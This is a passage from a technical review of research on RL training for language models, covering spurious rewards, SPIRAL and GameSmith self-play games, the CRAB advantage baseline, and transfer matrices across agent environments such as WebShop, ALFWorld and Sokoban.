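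Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's score on these problems, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that spurious rewards only help the model retrieve memorised answers. The experiment is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the earlier gains came from memory, because random rewards may instead have strengthened habits that help with competition problems but are little use for evaluating long expressions.

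Later work has not settled the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that such training activates stored answers, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a third view, which attributes the gains to the strength of the model. On this view, the clipping effect is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The review calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to measure what a model can already do. Two versions of a model trained on the same responses with the same random rewards changed by different amounts, so the starting model matters as well as the training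 data.

SPIRAL's gains don't closely follow the pattern that memorising the tests would produce. Its model gained 4.8 points on MATH-500, which Qwen2.5-Math reproduced most often, and 13.2 points on Minerva Math, where Qwen2.5-Math could complete only 0.4 percent of the shortened problems. But the largest gain, 19.2 points, came on problems from the 2023 AMC competition, and Qwen2.5-Math could complete 42 percent of a set of AMC problems. SPIRAL's model also belongs to the later Qwen3 series, which may have seen different problems in training.

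### SPIRAL's reply

Liu and colleagues reply that training against a random opponent did not help their model. They reason that playing against random moves gives randomised rewards that are positive on average, so this training should have raised the benchmark scores if spurious rewards were enough.

This is a weak test of the spurious-reward explanation because the model's rewards still depended partly on its own moves, whereas Shao and colleagues assigned rewards regardless of what the model wrote. A closer test would keep SPIRAL's self-play games but choose each winner by coin toss.

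The run against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite is better evidence. SPIRAL's models box their moves just as they box their answers to mathematics problems, and learning this format in a game could raise their benchmark scores. The model trained against Gemini learned to win most of its poker games, so it must have learned the rules and the format, yet it scored lower on the benchmarks than the model trained by self-play. Learning the format therefore can't account for all of the gain from self-play.

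SPIRAL also provides some evidence that longer reasoning did not cause the gains. With a separate baseline for each seat, the model's responses during training stayed between about 1,300 and 1,500 characters, while its general reasoning score rose from 40 to 47 percent. Without separate baselines, responses collapsed and the score fell from 44 to 40 percent, so the model does need to write out its reasoning. Its answers to mathematics problems could still have grown longer even when its training responses did not.

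### GameSmith's games

Some of SPIRAL's comparisons changed the games, the opponent and the amount of useful practice all at once. *GameSmith* (Li and colleagues, October 2026) separates more of the possible causes. It starts with SPIRAL's three games and uses GPT-5 to write new ones from three templates: placing marks on a grid, betting on cards, and trading resources.

Only the grid template produces games with perfect information, since players in the other games can't see each other's cards or valuations. It produced 13 of the 26 new games, so with tic-tac-toe, 14 of the 29 game families have perfect information. In one grid game, a player loses by completing a square in one colour. In another, each new stone flips the stones in line with it. In one card game, the hand with the higher exclusive or wins, and exclusive or is also the operation that gives perfect play in Nim.

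Each family also has variants, 336 in all. Of these, 173 change only the notation, such as the marks on the board, and 163 change the rules or the size.

Generated code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. To reduce this risk, the template's fixed code assigns rewards and controls what each player sees, while GPT-5 writes only the parts that differ between games. In a grid game, those parts determine which moves are legal, what a move does and who has won.

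Li and colleagues then replay each game with matching random seeds. Changing the notation must not change any result, while changing a rule must have an effect. Replacing an opponent's hidden cards must not change what the player sees before the cards are revealed. Qwen3-32B writes its own version of each game from the same description, without seeing GPT-5's code, and the two programs must agree on the result of every replay.

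To test these checks, Li and colleagues planted 30 faults in the three original games. The checks caught all of them, but only the comparison with Qwen's version detected code that swapped the winner and the loser. That fault is especially harmful because self-play would then train the model to lose.

### CRAB, a baseline for games that rarely repeat

Training has two stages. Qwen3-32B first plays the games against itself, and a smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then plays against itself and learns from the results.

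SPIRAL's running averages work poorly with so many variants. Each average starts at zero and gives each new result a weight of 5 percent, so after five games it has moved, on average, only 23 percent of the way to the true value. GameSmith replaces them with a corpus-regularised advantage baseline (CRAB).

CRAB combines two estimates of the expected return. The batch average, $\bar y$, comes from the other games in the current batch with the same rules, size and seat. The prior, $m$, is a prediction from a simple linear model of returns in earlier batches, so it exists even for a variant that the model has never played. The baseline is

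$$b=\frac{K\bar y+\kappa m}{K+\kappa},$$

where $K$ is the number of other games and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the prior. The main runs use five games per variant and $\kappa=4$. This gives $K=4$, so both estimates count equally. If the other four games are three wins and a loss, their average is 0.5, and with a prior of 0.1 the baseline is 0.3.

If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single return, $\tau^2$ the average squared error of the prior, and $w=K/(K+\kappa)$ the weight of the batch average, the expected squared error of the baseline is

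$$w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+(1-w)^2\tau^2.$$

Li and colleagues measured these errors by playing many games with a model from step 120 of training. The batch average alone had an error of 0.240, the prior 0.129, and the combination 0.096.

CRAB also subtracts half the estimated value of the current position. In grid games, the estimate is the minimax value if the result is certain within two moves, and otherwise the average result of 16 random continuations. With a baseline of 0.3, a move in a game the model goes on to win has an advantage of 0.7 from an even position but 0.2 from a position that was already won. Neither the baseline nor the position's value depends on the chosen move, so subtracting them doesn't bias the update.

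### Same teacher, different material

Li and colleagues tested the models on 13 benchmarks. Five cover mathematics, and the rest cover knowledge, logical deduction, and keeping track of objects and positions. To separate the effect of the games from that of the teacher, they also trained models on Qwen3-32B's solutions to non-game problems. Both sets of models trained on the same number of tokens. A format-only version used the new games' prompts and boxed moves but left out the reasoning.

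| Model | Untrained | Format only | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | New games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Distillation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gains, and reinforcement learning accounts for the other 2.4. When SPIRAL's running averages replace CRAB, self-play on the same new games adds only 0.2 points.

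The 2.4 points are also less certain than the 17.0. Two self-play runs that differed only in how they set $\kappa$ scored up to 1.7 points apart at the same training step. The reported self-play score also comes from a selected checkpoint, while the distilled model's score comes from the end of its run. Choosing among noisy scores tends to inflate the result. Still, self-play with CRAB improved all four models, so a small benefit is likely.

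The format-only result doesn't rule out the format explanation, even though every model got worse. The trained models gave their answers immediately, and most answers from the three larger models were in the square brackets used for game moves. Removing the teacher's reasoning had taught the models not to reason. A fairer control would keep the untrained model's own reasoning and only teach it to box the answer. But format can't explain the differences between the game and non-game versions, because all the versions learned the same format.

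It can still affect the size of the gain over the untrained model. SPIRAL and GameSmith both trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate Qwen3-32B on the same three games, and the resulting models scored almost the same on MATH-500, 74.2 percent in SPIRAL and 73.4 in GameSmith. But SPIRAL measured 73.4 percent for the untrained model and GameSmith measured 63.2, so the gain was 0.8 points in SPIRAL and 10.2 in GameSmith. Much of the apparent disagreement about imitation on this test comes from the difference in starting scores.

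### More games and a model they helped less

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score rose from 59.1 with 4 game families to 63.5 with 23, with the same number of recorded games. Each figure is the mean over three random selections of families. Variety therefore seems to help, although the main run with all 29 families scored 62.5, so a difference of one point may be noise.

With all 29 families, the average rose from 57.0 to 62.3 by about 1,000 game recordings and then levelled off. The model probably had many of the necessary skills already, since it gained so much from 1,000 recordings. Still, the level it reached depended on the training material.

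Unlike the other models, Mistral-Nemo gained more from non-game problems than from games. Non-game problems raised its average to 53.7, which was 5.8 points higher than its average after training on the new games, and SPIRAL's games lowered its average slightly. On GPQA, the graduate science test, its score fell from 32.2 to 20.1 percent after training on the new games. Before any of this training, it scored 16.1 percent on mathematics, about half the score of Qwen3-4B-Base. These results fit the view that games mostly help models use skills they already have, whereas worked problems can also teach missing ones. But one model is not enough to establish this, and Mistral-Nemo also differs from the Qwen models in its earlier training.

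### Algebra improves after other puzzles too

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) compares transfer from games with transfer from other kinds of generated problems. It provides more than 100 problem generators, with programs that check the answers. Its games are for one player, so training on them involves no self-play.

After reinforcement learning on the games, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 21.8 points on algebra, rising from 23.8 to 45.6 percent. It also gained 13.1 points on a category called cognition and 6.0 on geometry, but lost 2.2 on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the model learned to work with constraints and applied this skill to other tasks.

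The model's results on games make that explanation harder to accept. In a related experiment, training on a set of games raised the score on a game not in the set only from 0 to 3.3 percent, about 5 correct answers in 150 attempts. It would be strange if a skill learned in games helped so much with algebra and so little with another game. Training on algorithmic problems raised the algebra score even more, by 29.1 points, so much of the benefit may come from reinforcement learning on any problems that require careful steps.

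Learning the format may also contribute to the gains. The training reward includes up to 0.2 for correct formatting and 1.0 for a correct answer, and rewards rose sharply at the start as the model learned the format. The test scores count only correct answers, but a program has to find each answer before checking it, so better formatting could still raise the scores.

The starting model also matters when the rewards are correct. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points on MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1.

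### Self-play without a board

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) looks more closely at what self-play changes. It studies Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a model invents coding problems and then solves them. The model plays no board games, but it generates its own practice, as SPIRAL's model does.

The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the base models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play makes good answers more frequent but doesn't add to what the model could already produce. They also offer a proof that the trained model can't produce solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. This rules out little in practice, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability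 to almost any text.

Self-play also made the models' output less varied, as other reinforcement learning often does. It left about 45.7 percent of the larger model's parameters unchanged, a smaller share than after reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems but a larger share than after supervised training. These measurements show that self-play changes a model differently from the other two methods, but not whether it teaches new skills.

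Another experiment, by Chae and colleagues, bears on the argument for evenly matched opponents. They rewarded the model for inventing problems that it solved about half the time, which should be the most informative. Final accuracy fell by 2 percent. Apparently, an even chance of success doesn't make practice useful unless the problems are also worth solving.

### How much is left for the games

Copying a teacher explains most of GameSmith's overall gain on Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on non-game problems with the same teacher produces 15.3 of the 19.4 points. Using the new games instead adds 1.7 points, and self-play adds the remaining 2.4. Copying a teacher can't explain SPIRAL's self-play result, because that model had no teacher and still improved more than a model that imitated Qwen3-32B's games.

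The best-supported explanation is that games draw out skills the model already has. This fits the large differences between models, the quick gains from few transcripts and the broad effects of unrelated puzzles. Games could still contribute to the gains, since they may be a good way to make a model use those skills. Format may also account for part of the gain over an untrained model, while longer reasoning has the least support as an explanation.

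The mathematics scores suggest that the games contributed to the gains. About 43 percent of the non-game material came from competition mathematics, yet the new games produced better mathematics scores than that material in three of the four models. The lead was 5.1 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 7.2 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 5.8 for GLM-4-9B. Format and a common teacher can't explain this lead, but the choice of mathematics problems might, since other problems could have made a stronger comparison.

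Li and colleagues say the games contain no mathematics, but they also suggest that arithmetic in the new betting and trading games explains the improvement over SPIRAL's games. Players add card values, take remainders and calculate bonuses. If this arithmetic is the main cause, much of the benefit comes from games with hidden information. To measure how much the perfect-information games contribute, one could train one model on the 14 grid families and another on the 15 betting and trading families, with the same teacher and number of tokens.

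## Does training in one environment help an agent in another?

A mathematics problem needs only an answer. An agent must also learn which actions an environment accepts and how it responds to them. To find out whether this learning carries over, researchers build a transfer matrix. They train a separate copy of a model in each environment, test every copy in all of the environments, and subtract the untrained model's scores:

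$$\Delta_{ij}=S_{ij}-S_{0j}.$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the score in environment $j$ after training in environment $i$, and $S_{0j}$ is the untrained model's score in $j$. When $i=j$, the entry is the gain in the training environment. The other entries in a row measure how the same training changed the score in each of the other environments.

A positive entry can mean that the model learned the required output format rather than a skill useful for the tasks. Suppose a model could solve 40 percent of the tasks in each of two environments but writes its actions in the required format in only a quarter of its episodes, so it scores 10 percent in both. If training in one environment teaches it the format, its score in the other can rise to 40 percent even though it has learned nothing about the tasks there. A negative entry can also mislead if training taught the model to write in a way that the other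 environment rejects.

Changing the interface alone can make a large difference to an agent's score. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the survival game Craftax, using the same rules but three ways of showing the game. The model earned 11.4 percent of the maximum reward with a map drawn in text characters, 3.7 percent with a picture, and 0.3 percent with a list of squares and their coordinates. Each figure is an average of only five episodes, and the three views differ slightly in what they reveal.

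### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, made a full matrix for five environments. WebShop and ALFWorld are the shopping and household simulations described earlier. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid and handles objects. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, and tested them eight times on each task. These are the changes for the larger model, in points:

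| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | -2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | -9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | -1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
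| BabyAI | -18.3 | -1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | -3.2 |

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in other environments. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. Learning carried over much better to new tasks in the same environment. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

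More than 60 percent of the larger model's small net gain in unfamiliar environments came from tests in BabyAI. On average, training in other environments had no effect on the SearchQA score and slightly lowered the ALFWorld score. Xi and colleagues blame strict checking of actions and unhelpful feedback in those two environments. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action.

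The largest gain outside the training environment was on WebShop after training on SearchQA, and it seems to reflect a real skill. In one published example, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search bar and gets irrelevant products. After training on SearchQA, it searches for the key details and picks the right item. But both environments have an action called "search", so the matrix doesn't show whether the gain came from skill at searching or from practice with the command. Training on WebShop added only 2.1 points on SearchQA, so the transfer was mostly in one direction.

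Training on BabyAI raised the larger model's BabyAI score by 21.79 points but lowered its average score in the other environments by 3.23. Almost all of the loss came from WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Without WebShop, the average rose by 1.8 points. Xi and colleagues note that BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and they think the model came to depend on this list. WebShop doesn't provide one, but neither does TextCraft, where the model improved. After the same training, the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50. Dependence on the list may explain part of the loss, but it doesn't predict which scores will fall.

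### Training in several environments

The model mostly kept what it had learned in one environment when it was then trained in a second. Xi and colleagues tried all 20 ordered pairs of environments with the larger model. Its score in the first environment fell by 2.0 points on average after training in the second, and by 9.3 in the worst case, when it trained on TextCraft and then on SearchQA.

However, the earlier training rarely improved results in the second environment. Models with the earlier training scored higher than models trained in the second environment alone in only 5 of the 20 pairs, and on average they scored 2.3 points lower. The paper nevertheless describes their results as matching or exceeding those of models trained in the second environment alone. The best case was BabyAI followed by TextCraft, which scored 86.0 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for TextCraft training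 alone.

Training order also affected scores in environments outside the pair. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but adding BabyAI training reduced this to 23.0. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score of a BabyAI-trained model from 10.3 to 33.7. The damage from BabyAI was therefore reversible, at least by training on a task that, like WebShop, involves searching.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in all five environments, either one after another or in a random mixture. The two methods led to similar final performance, and the mixture gave good results in all five. This is useful for building an agent to work in those environments, but it isn't evidence of transfer to new ones, because the models had trained in all five.

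### Sokoban and the generalization tax

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) started from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that training in one environment nearly always hurt performance in others. They trained the model with GRPO in WebShop, ALFWorld, one-box Sokoban and ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory). They repeated each run with three seeds and averaged the success rates of the last four saved versions in each run.

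The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so there was no performance there to lose. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The other had supervised training on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld, mixed with the model's own episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop. These are the success rates, in percent, for the model with supervised training:

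| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | -2.2 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | -3.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | -4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | -6.7 |

All twelve scores fell in environments where the agent had not been trained. Sokoban was one of the better training environments only because it lowered scores less than most. The paper highlights that training in Sokoban led to a higher ScienceWorld score than training in ALFWorld did (13.0 versus 10.0 percent), although ALFWorld looks much more like a laboratory. Both scores were below the starting 18.0 percent, and training in WebShop led to a slightly higher score than either.

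Liu, Guan and colleagues attribute the order to two properties of the training environments. The first is how much information the agent has to read, measured by the average number of characters in a state (3,114 in Sokoban, 3,063 in WebShop, 2,851 in ScienceWorld and 1,572 in ALFWorld). The second is how much planning a task requires, measured by the average length of an episode. Sokoban and ScienceWorld score high on both measures, whereas ALFWorld has short state descriptions and WebShop has short episodes.

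Average steps per episode is a weak measure of planning because a failed episode counts as 50 steps, the maximum, however little planning it involved. If the model failed as often as it did in the tests, failures alone account for about 43 of Sokoban's average of 44.0 steps. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often the starting model failed. ALFWorld's average of 42.0 is only two steps below Sokoban's. With four environments, many other properties would rank them in the same order, and the researchers call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

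The amount an agent learns in its training environment does not fully explain how much it loses in others. Training on ALFWorld produced the largest gain there and the largest loss elsewhere, while training on ScienceWorld produced the smallest of each. To test whether the size of the gain explained the loss, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained on Sokoban for 300 steps instead of 150. This raised the gain on Sokoban to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6, but the average loss elsewhere grew to only 4.7 points, compared with ALFWorld's 6.7. However, the longer training lowered the score in ScienceWorld to 9.7 percent, which removed Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld in that environment.

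### Adding irrelevant text

The researchers tested the information explanation by adding irrelevant details to the state the agent read in half of the training episodes. In a household scene, for example, they might add a monitor showing a random shopping page, or a remark that the wall is blue. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

Changing the text helped in most cases. After WebShop training, the model with supervised preparation scored 25.8 percent in ALFWorld instead of 17.0, and 11.8 percent in Sokoban instead of 9.0. Across all 15 comparisons with the two starting models, scores improved by an average of 2.8 points. This result is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed only the text. The benefit could still come from practice at ignoring distractions rather than from richer information about the task.

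The remedy also leaves most of the problem in place. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the score was still below the starting model's.

Written reasoning mattered more in some cases. The model trained on ALFWorld had a 30.5 percent success rate on WebShop with reasoning, but only 1.0 percent when it trained and acted without it. In one comparison, the version without reasoning did better on ALFWorld itself, with 77.0 percent compared with 73.0. A model can apparently learn direct responses that work well in one environment and fail in another. Reasoning did not always help transfer, though. Models trained on WebShop did better at Sokoban without it.

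### Four games played from pictures

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that can read images. Their collection has 179 environments, and one of their matrices covers four games that take many turns. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones, and in Minesweeper the player uses number clues to avoid hidden mines. The scores are average rewards multiplied by 100:

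| Trained in | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | -2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Meng and colleagues call the transfer sparse and fragile. No game except FrozenLake improved by more than 10 points after training on another. Training on FrozenLake lowered the 2048 score by 2.7 points. They attribute this drop to cautious, local moves that work in FrozenLake but not in 2048, where every move shifts the whole board. They don't test this explanation, and they report no margins of error, so a drop this small may be noise.

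When models trained on one game were tested on the others, eleven of the twelve scores rose, but the untrained model scored close to zero in three of the four games, so those scores could hardly fall. Minesweeper training raised the FrozenLake score by 45 points, although finding hidden mines has little to do with walking across visible ice. The model may have learned to read a grid from a picture, or just to give a usable move. A control trained only to give legal moves would show how much of the gain requires no strategy.

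In other experiments from the same study, training on Sokoban largely failed when the prompt left out the rules. Adding captions to the pictures improved learning in all four environments where the researchers tried it, including Minesweeper and FrozenLake.

### One hundred text games at once

Measuring the effect of training on a broad mixture of environments takes a separate experiment, because each row of a matrix like this covers only one training environment. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a single Qwen3.5-4B model on 100 games from the GlyphBench collection, which all use the same kind of text map and named actions. The run had 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each, or about 1,000 episodes per game. On a scale from -1 to 1, the average return rose from 0.012 to 0.319.

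The test used new starting situations in the same 100 games. The result shows that one model can learn many sets of rules together, but not that it can play a game it has never trained on. Creus Castanyer and colleagues leave testing on unseen games for later work.

The researchers tested the game-trained model outside the games on Reasoning Gym, the collection of generated puzzles described earlier. Game training raised accuracy from 56.0 to 63.5 percent, while training on 100 mathematics problems gave 62.3 percent and training on 100 programming problems gave 59.0. When the researchers limited answers to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the mathematics-trained model did better than the game-trained one. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 22.6 to 6.5 percent after game training, so some of the improvement may come from finishing more answers.

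The results on agent tasks are less encouraging. Success fell from 9.6 to 7.2 percent on 500 software repairs from a test set called SWE-bench Verified and rose from 8.0 to 8.9 percent on 576 harder repairs, but neither change is clearly different from zero. Scores on mathematics competitions barely changed. All these results come from one training run.

### Why the matrices disagree

The studies by Xi and colleagues and by Liu, Guan and colleagues both include WebShop and ALFWorld, and both use GRPO. Their results for this pair can therefore be set side by side, in points:

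| Starting model | ALFWorld training, WebShop test | WebShop training, ALFWorld test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +6.6 | +9.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +5.7 | -2.4 |
| Llama 3.1, after brief WebShop training | -19.2 | -15.0 |
| Llama 3.1, after supervised training | -7.8 | -4.9 |

The results differ partly because the models had different training beforehand. Llama scored near zero on WebShop until the researchers trained it there. Training on ALFWorld then reduced its WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2 percent, still far above the original model's score. Xi and colleagues started with ordinary Qwen models, which had no such recent training that new training could undo.

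The preparation also affected which abilities the models kept. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell by 56 percent of its starting value in the briefly trained model, but by only 11 percent in the model given supervised training that included WebShop episodes. That supervised training did not include Sokoban, and after WebShop training this model's Sokoban score fell by 36 percent, while the briefly trained model's rose slightly.

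Longer training tends to make the losses in other environments worse. When Liu, Guan and colleagues extended their Sokoban and ScienceWorld runs, six of the eight scores in other environments fell further. A matrix made early in training could therefore show smaller losses than one made later from the same runs.

The interface can change the results too. Liu, Guan and colleagues had to describe Sokoban by coordinates because Llama did not learn meaningfully from the usual grid of symbols, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better with a grid in Craftax. Scoring also differs, as Xi and colleagues give partial credit in WebShop, whereas Liu, Guan and colleagues reward only complete success.

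Recent preparation can't explain why WebShop training lowered the briefly trained Llama's ALFWorld score by 15.0 points, because that model's preparation had not included ALFWorld. The opposite effects of BabyAI training on WebShop are even harder to explain, because the two Qwen models shared an interface and a training method and differed only in size. Testing each task eight times doesn't show how much the results would differ after a second training run, so one of these effects may be due to chance.

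Transfer may depend as much on the training task as on the environment. In Liu, Guan and colleagues' matrix, training in ScienceWorld slightly lowered performance in ALFWorld. *State2State* reports a gain between the same two environments when the model practised reaching states that an explorer had found. This worked better than practising ScienceWorld's human-written tasks.

Similarity is also an unreliable guide to transfer. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning on 15 roles in word and grid games. Training for the two roles in Taboo, giving clues and guessing, changed the model's parameters in similar ways, yet training for either role lowered performance in the other by about 13 points. Grid games transferred best overall, even to some word games. *From Passive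 Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), however, used reinforcement learning in six social tasks and found the strongest transfer between tasks with similar interaction structures. It also found that training on a calendar task caused large drops in performance on a Craigslist task and a job interview task.

### How many environments current agents train in

Developers of general agents now use far more environments than these matrices cover, but published totals count different things. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the numbers of tasks, environments, and attempts at each task in each environment. If every task runs equally often in every environment, the number of episodes is the product of the three. A total of 8,000 episodes may therefore come from only ten environments, with 100 tasks each attempted eight times in every environment.

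The largest figure comes from codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trained in 51 million sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers. That figure counts running copies, and many copies can contain the same environment. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, similarly describes tens of thousands of sandboxes running at once. Kuaishou trained separate models for software repair, web programming, terminal use, web search and general work, then combined them by distillation. An earlier report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes reinforcement learning in a mixture of real and synthetic environments.

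Studies use from hundreds to thousands of distinct environments. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) started with 14,399 command-line environments and kept about 3,500 after removing those that were faulty or that a capable agent couldn't solve. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, had 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments, before filtering, for its general tool-use stage. This stage raised scores on two outside tests of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points without lowering scores in mathematics, science or programming.

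In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent as the number of training environments increased from zero to 1,978. Most of the improvement came from the first 500. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that gains from adding environments level off quickly unless the new ones differ from those already used. GameSmith's results with more families of games are consistent with this.

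These gains are much larger than most in the small matrices, but the training environments are also more similar to the tests. The 1,000 environments in the Rufus-Air pool and the outside tests all involve calling software tools, so they may differ less from one another than WebShop does from BabyAI. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that new tasks under the same rules shouldn't count as new worlds, and that agents trained in a few fixed environments often fail when the rules change.

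More environments can also mean more training, which makes it harder to tell whether variety caused any improvement. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) avoids this problem by using 7,680 training samples in every run, however many environments they come from. It reserves 30 of the 200 environments for testing.
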